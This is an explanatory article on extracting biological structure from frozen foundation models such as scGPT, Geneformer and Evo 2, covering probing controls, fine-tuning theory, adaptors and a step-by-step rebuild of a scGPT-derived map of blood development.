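# Reading Biological Structure out of Frozen Foundation Models

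## Foundation models of biology and what it means to freeze one

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on broad, unlabelled data and that other people then reuse for many tasks. The approach comes from language modelling, and biologists have applied it to cells, proteins and genomes, where raw measurements are plentiful and expert labels are scarce. The initial training, called pretraining, sets the model's weights, the many numbers it uses to compute its outputs. People who reuse the model can either keep adjusting the weights to suit the new task or freeze the model, which means leaving the weights unchanged.

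Freezing takes little compute, and sometimes it is the only option. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* that much single-cell work is exploratory, so researchers don't know beforehand which cell types a sample holds and have no labels for further training. Freezing also makes results easier to interpret. If the weights stay fixed, any biological structure recovered must come from the pretrained network, the raw input or any small layer trained on top, and researchers can use controls to tell these apart. Once training on the new task has altered millions of weights, it is much harder to tell what pretraining contributed.

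### The data and the four models

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. A cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, so the counts give a rough picture of what the cell is doing. Each cell becomes a vector of about 20,000 whole numbers, one per gene, most of them zero. A zero can mean that the gene was silent or that the measurement missed its RNA, so the number of detected genes depends on the laboratory method as well as on the cell. A protein is simpler to represent, as a string over an alphabet of twenty amino acids. A genome is a string over four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for the nucleotides of DNA.

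Four models appear repeatedly in this research, all trained on some version of a fill-in-the-blank exercise whose answers come from the data.

scGPT works on cells. Its developers pretrained the version known as "whole-human" on about 33 million non-cancerous human cells. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and a width of 512, which means that every gene in the input passes through the network as a vector of 512 numbers. As Kedzierska and colleagues describe it, preprocessing sorts a cell's expression values into 50 bins, and the network adds a vector for the gene's identity to a vector for its bin. Training hides some of the bins and has the network predict them, once from the visible genes alone and once more with the help of a single vector that summarises the whole cell. That summary vector is the cell embedding.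 One input holds 1,200 genes, according to Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, so a cell with more detected genes than that does not fit in whole.

Geneformer also works on cells, but it discards the expression values and keeps only their order. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, divide each gene's expression by its typical value across the whole training corpus, then sort the genes from highest to lowest. This moves housekeeping genes, which are active in nearly every cell, down the list and genes that mark a particular cell state up. Training hides 15% of the genes, and the network predicts which of 20,271 genes belongs in each gap. The original 2021 model had about 10 million weights, in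 six layers of width 256, and learned from roughly 30 million cells. The largest current model has 316 million weights, in 18 layers of width 1,152, and learned from about 104 million cells.

Meta trained ESM-2 to predict hidden amino acids in a protein sequence from the rest of the sequence. Evolution limits which amino acids can occur together in a working protein, so a network that captures those limits predicts the hidden amino acids better.

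Evo 2 reads DNA from left to right and predicts the next nucleotide, much as the model behind a chatbot predicts the next word. It comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. The review *From rules to foundation models* reports that Evo 2 was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 100,000 genomes and can take inputs of up to about a million nucleotides.

### Weights, embeddings and attention heads

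A model's weights are the same for every input. An embedding is the vector that the network computes from one input using those weights. Freezing fixes only the weights, so a frozen scGPT still produces a different embedding for every cell.

"Gene embedding" can mean either a vector stored in a model's weights or one the model computes from input cells. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* uses both. For Geneformer, it takes the single vector stored in the weights for each gene, which does not change with the input. For scGPT, it runs 256 cells from a tissue through the network and averages each gene's vectors across those cells at each layer, so only the scGPT vectors can reflect the tissue.

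A frozen model can also give more than one embedding per cell. Kedzierska and colleagues average Geneformer's gene vectors, while Chen and colleagues use the vector of a special marker at the start of the gene list. They take it from the second-to-last layer because they consider the last layer too closely tied to the pretraining task. Two studies of "the frozen Geneformer embedding" may therefore use different vectors.

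The component inside a transformer that mixes information between genes is the attention head. Let $X$ be a table with one row of 512 numbers for each of the $n$ genes in a cell. One head of scGPT computes

$$\text{head}(X) = A\,V, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right),$$

$$Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V.$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have 512 rows and 64 columns. Multiplying row $i$ of $Q$ (the "query" of gene $i$) by row $j$ of $K$ (the "key" of gene $j$) entry by entry and summing the products gives a matching score. The softmax turns the scores for gene $i$ into positive shares that add up to 1. The new vector for gene $i$ is the average of the rows of $V$, weighted by those shares. Joining the 64-number outputs of eight heads restores the width of 512.

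The three $W$ matrices are weights. Together they contain 98,304 numbers per head, which are the same for every cell. The table $A$, which has $n$ rows and $n$ columns (up to 1,200 by 1,200), is not a weight because it changes with each cell. *Single-cell foundation models*, a 2025 review, presents attention as a way to learn which genes vary together and which have regulatory connections. The formula guarantees only the mixing, so experiments are needed to determine whether a large entry in $A$ corresponds to regulation in the cell.

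### Five ways to reuse a pretrained model

Suppose a laboratory wants to name the cell types in a new dataset, the target data. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu et al., 2019) gives a compact notation for the options for using a pretrained network, though it was devised for text. The pretrained network is written $\phi_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ are the weights.

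The laboratory can use the embeddings $\phi_w(x)$ directly, without training anything on the target data, for instance by clustering the cells and looking at the groups. It can also apply a small head, $\chi_v$, trained on a different dataset, and compute $\chi_v(\phi_w(x))$ with both $v$ and $w$ fixed. If it has some labels of its own, it can fit the head on those and keep $w$ frozen.

A linear classifier from a 512-number embedding to 34 cell types has one coefficient for each pair of embedding entry and cell type, plus one constant per type, for a total of $512 \times 34 + 34 = 17{,}442$ parameters. Kedzierska and colleagues put scGPT at three times the size of Geneformer's 10-million-parameter version, so scGPT has tens of millions of parameters and the classifier has less than 0.1% as many.

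Adaptors act inside the network while the original weights stay frozen. Houlsby and colleagues insert small modules after each sub-layer. Each module reduces the vector from width $d$ to a smaller width $m$ and then expands it back, which adds $2md + d + m$ parameters. The modules initially change their input very little, so the network begins training close to its pretrained state. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, this method scored 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters.

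Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) achieves the same thing by adding a correction to an existing weight matrix. As Chen and colleagues explain, a full correction to an $N \times N$ matrix has $N^2$ free parameters, but the product of an $N \times r$ and an $r \times N$ matrix has only $2Nr$. With $N = 512$ and $r = 32$, the rank they used for cell-level tasks, this reduces the number of parameters from 262,144 to 32,768.

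Full fine-tuning drops the restriction and lets every weight in $w$ move.

| Way of reuse | What the target data train | Trained parameters (scGPT, 34 cell types) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings as they are | Nothing | 0 |
| Head trained elsewhere, applied unchanged | Nothing | 0 |
| Frozen embeddings, linear classifier | The classifier | 17,442 |
| LoRA of rank 32 on the query, key and value matrices, with classifier | The corrections and the classifier | About 1.2 million |
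| Full fine-tuning | Everything | Tens of millions |

### What "zero-shot" covers

In the strict sense, a zero-shot result involves no training on the target data. Kedzierska and colleagues use the word this way, as does *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of mutations in ACVRL1, a gene behind an inherited disease of the blood vessels. The study gives Evo 2 a stretch of 8,192 DNA letters with and without a mutation, and scores the mutation by how much less probable it makes the sequence. On 309 labelled variants, the score separated harmful from benign with an AUROC of 0.797 (defined below), though only 13 of the variants were benign and the confidence interval runs from 0.656 to 0.921.

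Some authors also use the word for a head trained on other data. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) uses it this way for a map of blood development that he extracted from scGPT, fitted on one collection of immune cells and applied to another. Here too, nothing is fitted to the target data, but the head did learn from labels, and some of its success may be due to them rather than to scGPT.

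Chen and colleagues use "zero-shot" loosely, for Geneformer scores that come from training a linear layer on frozen embeddings. In one test they sort cells into 159 combinations of tissue and cell type, training on 434,994 labelled cells. A linear layer that maps 1,152 numbers to 159 classes, with a constant for each class, has 183,327 parameters. This is a reasonable test of whether the embedding separates the classes, but it only weakly supports their remark that zero-shot performance is especially valuable where no task-specific data exist, because training the layer requires labels. Their "few-shot" setting, confusingly, unfreezes every layer and trains on 100 cells.

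### Four claims that need separate evidence

A classifier that scores well on frozen embeddings is evidence only that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a readout can recover it. Readouts used to test what a model encodes are called probes. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of Evo 2's 26th layer that identified antibiotic-resistance genes with an AUROC of 0.888.

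Whether pretraining put the information there is a separate question, because a network with random weights also passes on much of its input, and a classifier can often use what gets through. The natural control is to repeat the test on an untrained copy of the model. Kedzierska and colleagues did this with scGPT and found that the pretrained versions had a higher median score for separating cell types, with a clear gain on one blood dataset.

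Another claim is that the *model uses the information*, meaning that its output depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) split Geneformer's internal vectors into thousands of simpler components, deleted 50 of them one at a time and measured how the predictions changed. The median deletion changed predictions for genes in the component's known biological theme 2.36 times as much as for other genes. This establishes causation only inside the model. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov separates model-internal causes from biological ones, the real regulatory links between genes in a cell, and tests the model-internal causes against the biological ones.

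The final claim is that the structure is *more than simple statistics of the input*. Guntoro and colleagues guarded against the simplest explanations by pairing each resistance gene with an ordinary gene from the same assembled genome, with a similar length and a similar proportion of the letters G and C. This matching does not by itself rule out other shortcuts, such as using the frequency of short DNA sequences.

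A pretrained model can outperform an untrained one and still do worse than a simple baseline. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) reports how well embeddings recover cell types, scored by macro-F1. Untrained networks scored 0.44 and pretrained ones 0.64 to 0.66, so pretraining clearly helped. But principal components of a table recording only whether each gene was detected in each cell scored 0.73. scGPT did beat this kind of baseline, scoring 0.81 against 0.67 for a projection of a similar table.

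### Scores and baselines

AUROC (also written ROC-AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used for yes-or-no questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The estimate is unstable when either group has few cases, which is why the interval for the ACVRL1 variants is wide.

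Macro-F1 suits questions with many classes. For each class, precision $P$ is the fraction of cells given that label that belong to the class, and recall $R$ is the fraction of cells in the class that are given the label. The F1 score for the class is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the unweighted mean over classes, so a rare cell type counts as much as a common one. For example, on 95 T cells and 5 stem cells, a classifier that labels every cell a T cell has 95% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.97 for T cells and 0 for stem cells, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.49.

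Spearman correlation, $\rho$, compares two orderings by taking the ordinary correlation of their ranks. It is 1 if the orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. It is the usual score for pseudotime, an inferred ordering of cells along a developmental path. Since an algorithm may number the path from either end, some authors report the absolute value.

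A model's score means little without scores from simpler methods on the same data. The simplest baseline uses no learned representation and keeps only the genes whose expression varies most across the dataset, 2,000 of them in the tests by Kedzierska and colleagues. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the cells differ most and describes each cell by its position along them. scVI is a small neural network, a variational autoencoder that compresses each cell to a short vector and learns by reconstructing the cell's counts from that vector.

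The comparison is not quite even, because Kedzierska and colleagues trained scVI from scratch on each target dataset and gave it batch labels (which cells the laboratory processed together), while scGPT and Geneformer stayed frozen and had no such labels. They defend this as realistic because a laboratory can train a small model more easily than it can fine-tune a large one. This is the right test for somebody choosing a tool, but it is a severe test of what a network learned in pretraining, since scVI has already been trained on the cells used for scoring.

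## Theory: what a frozen representation can and cannot supply

A frozen model computes its embeddings from measured expression values, so an embedding cannot contain more information about a cell's type than those values do. This follows from the data-processing inequality.

### The data-processing inequality

Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the measured input and $Z = \phi_w(X)$ the embedding. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The inequality is

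$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

To prove it, expand the information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X \mid Z).$$

Since $X$ determines $Z$, the embedding adds no information about the label once $X is known, so $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is zero. The last term, $I(Y;X \mid Z)$, is the information about the label that is lost between $X$ and $Z$, and it cannot be negative. scGPT can lose some of this information before its first layer, when preprocessing bins the expression values and leaves out genes beyond the limit of 1,200.

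The inequality holds for every network, however large or well trained. But it concerns an ideal predictor that knows exactly how labels depend on inputs, whereas a laboratory with 50 labelled cells has to estimate that dependence. Pretraining can help with the estimate by encoding the relevant information in a form that a small readout can learn to extract from few examples.

Suppose two cell types differ in their average expression across 1,200 genes, and the distance between the two averages is 4 units, where one unit is the random variation of a single gene. A classifier assigns each new cell to the nearer of the two averages, which it estimates from the labelled cells, half from each type. With unlimited labels it would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose a pretrained model reduces each cell to 10 numbers with the same amount of noise in each. In one version the 10 numbers keep the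 whole distance of 4 units, and in the other they keep only 2. The expected accuracies are:

| Input to the classifier | 50 labelled cells | 5,000 labelled cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 genes | 77% | 97% |
| 10 numbers, full distance kept | 97% | 98% |
| 10 numbers, half the distance kept | 82% | 84% |

With 50 labels, even the embedding that lost half the distance outperforms the full data, because the errors in estimating 1,200 averages outweigh the signal. With 5,000 labels, the full data outperforms that embedding. A frozen embedding is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, and its advantage can disappear as more are added.

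The 50-cell case also shows why a good fit to training data means little in high dimensions. A linear classifier on 1,200 genes can reproduce any labelling of 50 cells, including a random one, unless the cells are affinely dependent, as when two are identical. With only 10 numbers per cell, it can reproduce $2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{49}{k} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{10}$ of the $2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$ possible labellings, or about one in 52,000.

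The 10 numbers need not come from a foundation model, however. PCA also compresses cells without labels and could bring the same gain.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning is also bound by the inequality, since the tuned network's output is still a function of $x$. But it can change $\phi_w$ so that the network keeps information the frozen version discarded, which usually helps on new examples from the same source as the training data.

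Fine-tuning can hurt performance on data from a different source. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed this for image classifiers by comparing three methods on ten shifts between training and test data. In one shift, for example, classifiers trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects.

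| Method | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, shifted source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout on frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The explanation is easiest to follow in a linear model, $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$, where $B$ holds the pretrained features and $v$ is the readout. With training inputs in the rows of $X$ and their labels in $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is

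$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X.$$

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Training therefore changes how the features respond along directions that the training data cover and leaves their response along all other directions unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

Consider a model with two input coordinates, one pretrained feature $B = (1, 1)$ and a true rule $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. A readout of $v = 2$ on this feature is correct everywhere. If $x_2 = 0$ in all the training data, a readout trained on the frozen feature learns $v = 2$ from $x_1$ alone, which also gives the correct coefficient for $x_2$. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes both $v$ and the first entry of $B$, keeping $v^2 - B_1^2$ at its starting value of $-1$. It stops when $vB_1 = 2$, at $v \approx 1.25$ and $B_1 \approx 1.60$. The second entry of $B$ is still 1, so the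 fitted rule is $y = 2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. This rule fits the training data perfectly but is off by more than a third on any input where only $x_2$ is nonzero.

Starting fine-tuning from $v = 2$ avoids the problem because the training error is already zero, so the parameters don't change. This is why the two-step method trains the readout first, then fine-tunes. With real networks, it had the best average on both kinds of data.

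For the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning. When the shifted inputs vary equally in all directions, it reads

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shifted}}} \;\ge\; \frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min\left(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)}{\left(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)^2} \;-\; \epsilon .$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $w_\star$ is the true rule, and $\varphi$ measures how far the readout starts from the correct one. $\theta$ is the angle between the directions the features capture and the directions absent from the training data, and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the image models by stopping each method at its best point on the shifted data, and fine-tuning still scored lower than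 the frozen features (61.3% versus 67.1%).

For anyone working with cells, it matters that $\epsilon$ is subtracted in the bound, because if the pretrained features are poor, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the experiments, fine-tuning outperformed the frozen features on shifted data when the features came from a weaker pretraining method, and also when the shift was slight. On CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the training set's source, it scored 92.3% against 82.7% for the frozen features. Direct evidence for the mechanism is more modest. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of same-source images by an average distance of 0.0188, about 13% more than the 0.0167 for shifted images. Training the readout first cut both distances to roughly a twentieth.

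The linear model carries over to cells fairly naturally. A gene that is silent in every fine-tuning cell is a direction absent from the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning on blood changes the response to blood genes but not to a liver gene. A transformer shares its weights across genes, so it will separate the two responses less cleanly. The argument also assumes that pretraining covered both tissues well, which must be tested experimentally for each cell model.

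### Probes that learn the task themselves

Freezing a network prevents training from distorting its features, but a probe's high accuracy may still reflect the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

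Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "the" might be label 17 in every sentence. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

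A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. By accuracy alone, the second probe is slightly better, although it fit the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. On a harder task, linking each word to its grammatical parent, a hidden-layer probe did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, mostly did not help.

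Selectivity also differed much more than accuracy between a trained and an untrained network. Linear probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network mostly preserves the identity of each input word, and the probe learns each word's usual part of speech.

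That explanation reveals a weakness in the method. A representation that passes on word identity makes the random labels easier to learn, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a prompt-based probe. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but a separate test suggested the opposite. Even so, selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, presents it as the baseline for probes.

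Applying the recipe to cells requires attaching the random labels to something that recurs, such as the donor, the processing batch or a band of detected-gene counts. A word occurs in both training and test sentences, so its random label can carry over from one to the other, but a cell occurs only once. If every cell gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out cells, and even a very flexible probe scores at chance on the control.

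*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control for language-model probes that could be adapted to biology. The probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. A similar control for a disease probe would shuffle labels among cells with similar numbers of detected genes.

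### Information in memory that the program never computes

Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. Kendiukhov encountered this objection in an online discussion of his scGPT work, which he had introduced by citing a finding from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Goodfire had reported that distances between species in Evo 2's activations follow the evolutionary tree.

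A critic in the discussion answered that a very crude encoding would do as well. Suppose evolution only replaced single DNA letters, and a genome is encoded by turning each letter into four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The squared distance between two genomes is then exactly twice the number of positions at which they differ. Species that split recently differ at few positions, so the distances follow the tree even though the encoding contains no knowledge of evolution. Goodfire had similarly warned that very similar sequences produce similar activations whatever the model represents, and had designed its dataset to remove this effect. The critic doubted that the design went far enough. Another participant added that related species also tend to have similar whole-genome properties, such as the proportion of G and C, and that the design would not remove this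 similarity.

The critic's broader example was a computer running a video game. A tired player reacts slowly and misses jumps, which leaves traces in the machine's memory. With enough recordings, somebody could probably train a linear probe on that memory to tell tired players from rested ones, even though the game's code has no variable for tiredness and never computes it.

Kendiukhov replied that the interesting part of the Evo 2 result was the structure's form, a compact, detectable, low-dimensional surface inside a much larger space. He took this form as some evidence that the model uses the structure. The critic agreed that it was evidence but called it weak, because the same form would probably appear in a model that did not use the structure.

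Their disagreement comes down to one ratio, the probability of finding a compact structure if the model uses it divided by the probability of finding one if it does not. If these probabilities were, for example, 0.9 and 0.8, someone who was 30% confident that the model uses the structure should become only about 33% confident after finding that it is compact. If the second probability were 0.2, the same finding would raise their confidence to about 66%.

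To support the low ratio, the critic cited the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection to fewer dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points. By this argument, any tree readable from the full activations would also be readable from a small random slice. But the lemma doesn't guarantee this for a projection as small as Kendiukhov's map of blood development, which has 8 to 10 dimensions. The standard form requires about 330 dimensions to keep all squared distances among 1,000 points within 50% of their true values. A random projection to 10 dimensions typically changes a squared distance by about 45%, although a broad ordering of near and far could survive that. The critic anticipated this objection and doubted that anyone had worked out how small a structure to expect by chance. Comparing the structure with random projections of the same size, and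 with the result of the same search in an untrained network, would give an estimate. Neither comparison would show that the model uses the structure, which would take an intervention such as the swap experiments on scGPT-style models.

### How little an adaptor has to add

An adaptor raises the same question in another form. If a small trained module makes a frozen model good at a task, either the module learned the task or the model was already most of the way there. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this on 18 language models and 17 tasks in reasoning, knowledge and text classification. For each layer, they took the difference between the adapted and the original hidden state and split it into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input:

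$$h^{\text{adapted}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) = \bar{F} + \tilde{F}(x).$$

With LoRA, the average part $\bar{F}$ accounted for 83% of the squared length of the change. Keeping only the constant part of LoRA's correction at each weight matrix preserved 85% of the accuracy gain.

They then trained the constant part directly with a "shift adapter", which adds one learned vector per layer, the same for every input, and leaves everything else frozen.

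| Method | Mean accuracy | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adaptation | 0.620 | |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 | 0.126 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.745 | 0.125 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 | 0.098 |

On one model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. The shift is the same vector for every input, so any difference between two answers has to come from the frozen network. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the ability and that adaptation mostly activates it.

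Gröger and colleagues also found that removing the constant part from LoRA left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. So the constant part is enough to produce most of the improvement, but LoRA can also produce most of it without the constant part. A shift adapter did as well as LoRA even on tasks built around an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher or a random lookup table, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. A few tens of thousands of constants can therefore store new facts, and a small adapter's success does not by itself prove that the model already had the knowledge. Gröger and colleagues therefore test on inputs absent from training, and count the ability as memorised rather than the model's own if the gain appears only on training items.

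Their strongest evidence that pretraining matters comes from OLMo-2-7B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. After 9 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text, a shift raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. Adaptation did not help on science and expert questions until about 105 billion tokens, and before that the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer. At the early checkpoint, LoRA got the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, compared with 7 or 8 for the shift. The shift did not match LoRA until 105 billion tokens.

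This may help explain an older, seemingly contrary result. Houlsby and colleagues found in 2019 that training only BERT's layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift each channel, was not enough for good performance. BERT was a much smaller model trained on much less text, so it may have had less ability for a small adjustment to bring out. On their 17 additional text tasks, adapters scored 73.3% and full fine-tuning 73.7%, but a search over models without BERT reached 72.7%. Because pretraining added only about a point, the near-tie between adapters and fine-tuning is weak evidence about what information the frozen model contained.

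Gröger and colleagues tested no biological models, and their results may not carry over from language to cells. A language model can already answer a question in words, whereas scGPT has no built-in output for "monocyte" and needs a trained readout whatever else changes. Adding a constant to its final embedding would not help, because a linear readout already has a constant for each cell type. A shift could help only inside the network, where later layers would process it together with the cell's data. For scGPT, that would take 12 vectors of 512 numbers, or 6,144 parameters, about a third as many as the 34-type classifier has.

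## Extracting a map of blood development from scGPT, step by step

Blood cells develop along a branching tree. A stem cell in the bone marrow gives rise to progenitors with fewer and fewer possible fates, and the branches end in red blood cells, granulocytes, monocytes and macrophages, B cells and antibody-making plasma cells, or T cells and natural killer cells. Biologists know this tree well enough to evaluate a frozen cell model against it. Kendiukhov extracted from scGPT a small map that turns a cell's expression values into ten coordinates, so that the angle between two cells grows with the number of developmental steps between them. Using the map does not require running scGPT.

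The method has three stages. Stage 1 multiplies the expression values by fixed matrices exported from scGPT. In Stage 2, a small trained adaptor reduces the result to ten numbers. In Stage 3, a readout turns those numbers into a prediction, such as a cell type.

### The search that found it

Kendiukhov started with a broad automated search rather than with blood. One AI agent ran experiments and another tried to reject the results. The experiments varied the biological target (developmental order, gene regulation or communication between cells), the features taken from scGPT, and the method for fitting a low-dimensional surface to them. A candidate survived only if it met every threshold:

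| Check | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Whether neighbours on the map were also neighbours in the input | At least 0.80 |
| Held-out correlation | Spearman correlation between map distances and known biological distances, for held-out random samples, donors and branches of the tree | At least 0.20 for each |
| Blocked permutation test | How often a shuffle that respects donor and tissue groups matches the real score | p of at most 0.001 |

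Trustworthiness is 1 when no point has a false neighbour on the map and about 0.5 when the points lie at random. The permutation test needs at least 999 shuffles to reach its threshold. The blood map's p-value of 0.0005 is what 1,999 shuffles would give if none matched the real score.

The reviewing agent rejected dozens of candidates before hypothesis 65, the blood map, passed. Hypothesis 66 used the same pipeline with a different biological target and failed, which Kendiukhov takes as evidence that the pipeline does not produce a positive result for every target. One failure can't show how often the pipeline would produce a false positive. If a search tried 50 candidates with no real signal, the permutation threshold alone would let at least one through about 5% of the time. The threshold also doesn't rule out candidates that pass for an uninteresting reason, such as related cell types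 having similar expression.

Results in a sister project also depended on the choice of control. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had a language model propose, code and run tests of 141 hypotheses about gene embeddings over 52 rounds. Of the 111 hypotheses in the nine main families, about 27 were positive under the first control applied to them, and fewer than 15 remained positive under the strictest.

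After the blood hypothesis passed, Kendiukhov did the rest of the work himself, including the external tests and the benchmark. He also applied the same steps to a second candidate that survived the search, a map of communication between cells.

### Averaging cells into anchors

Single-cell measurements are noisy, and some cell types are far more common than others. Kendiukhov therefore took immune cells from Tabula Sapiens, a public atlas of human cells from many organs and donors, and averaged all cells that shared a donor, a tissue and a cell type. He calls each average an anchor, so all the monocytes from one donor's spleen, for example, form one anchor. Averaging 100 cells cuts independent noise to a tenth, and a rare type from one donor counts as much as a common one.

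The training panel had 298 anchors from five tissues and seven branches of the tree. For testing, he built 616 anchors from 564,253 other Tabula Sapiens cells, using cell identifiers to exclude every training cell, and 165 anchors from a separate collection of seven cohorts.

Kendiukhov describes an anchor as an average of scGPT embeddings, but a cell embedding has 512 numbers and Stage 1 takes 1,200, one per gene. Stage 1 therefore probably receives expression values. His timings fit this, since computing the Stage 1 features and training the adaptor took about 100 seconds, while running the cells through scGPT took 5,164. Stage 1 is linear, so averaging the cells before or after it gives the same anchor.

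### Stage 1: multiplying expression by exported matrices

Let $x$ be a row of 1,200 expression values for one cell or anchor. Kendiukhov's expression baseline uses $\log(1 + \text{count})$, and a rebuild would sensibly do the same. For each of scGPT's 12 layers $\ell$ and 8 heads $h$ he exports a matrix $A_{\ell,h}$ with 1,200 rows and 1,200 columns. He averages these matrices over the early, middle and late layers to get $A_{\text{early}}$, $A_{\text{mid}}$ and $A_{\text{late}}$. If the three blocks are equal, each average covers four layers and 32 heads. Subtracting each average from the one before it gives two difference matrices, $E_1 = A_{\text{early}} - A_{\text{mid}}$ and $E_2 = A_{\text{mid}} - A_{\text{late}}$. Stage 1 multiplies $x$ by each of them and joins the results:

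$$f(x) = \left[\,xE_1\;;\;\; xE_2\,\right],$$

which has $2 \times 1{,}200 = 2{,}400$ entries. For a cell that expresses only one gene, at a value of 2, the first 1,200 entries are twice the difference between that gene's row in $A_{\text{early}}$ and its row in $A_{\text{mid}}$. Nothing in this stage involves training or labels.

Kendiukhov calls the result "drift". His intuition is that successive layers refine each gene's representation, so the change from layer to layer may trace a cell's development. In scGPT, each layer works on the previous layer's output, but the formula uses the same $x$ in all three products. The differences therefore compare three matrices acting on one input and do not track how a cell's representation changes through the network.

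### Stage 2: fitting ten coordinates to the blood tree

Stage 2 reduces the 2,400 numbers to ten. Writing $f_i$ for the Stage 1 output of anchor $i$, the adaptor computes coordinates $z_i$ and a predicted distance between each pair of anchors:

$$z_i = W_{\text{enc}}(f_i - b), \qquad \hat{d}_{ij} = \beta \arccos\big(\cos(z_i, z_j)\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has 10 rows and 2,400 columns, $b$ is an offset of 2,400 numbers, and $\beta$ converts angles into developmental steps. Training minimises

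$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{d} - d_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert W_{\text{enc}}^{+} z + b - f \rVert^2 .$$

The targets $d_{\text{target}}$ come from a curated ontology of blood-cell stages, for example by counting the steps between two cell types. The 298 anchors give 44,253 pairs to fit.

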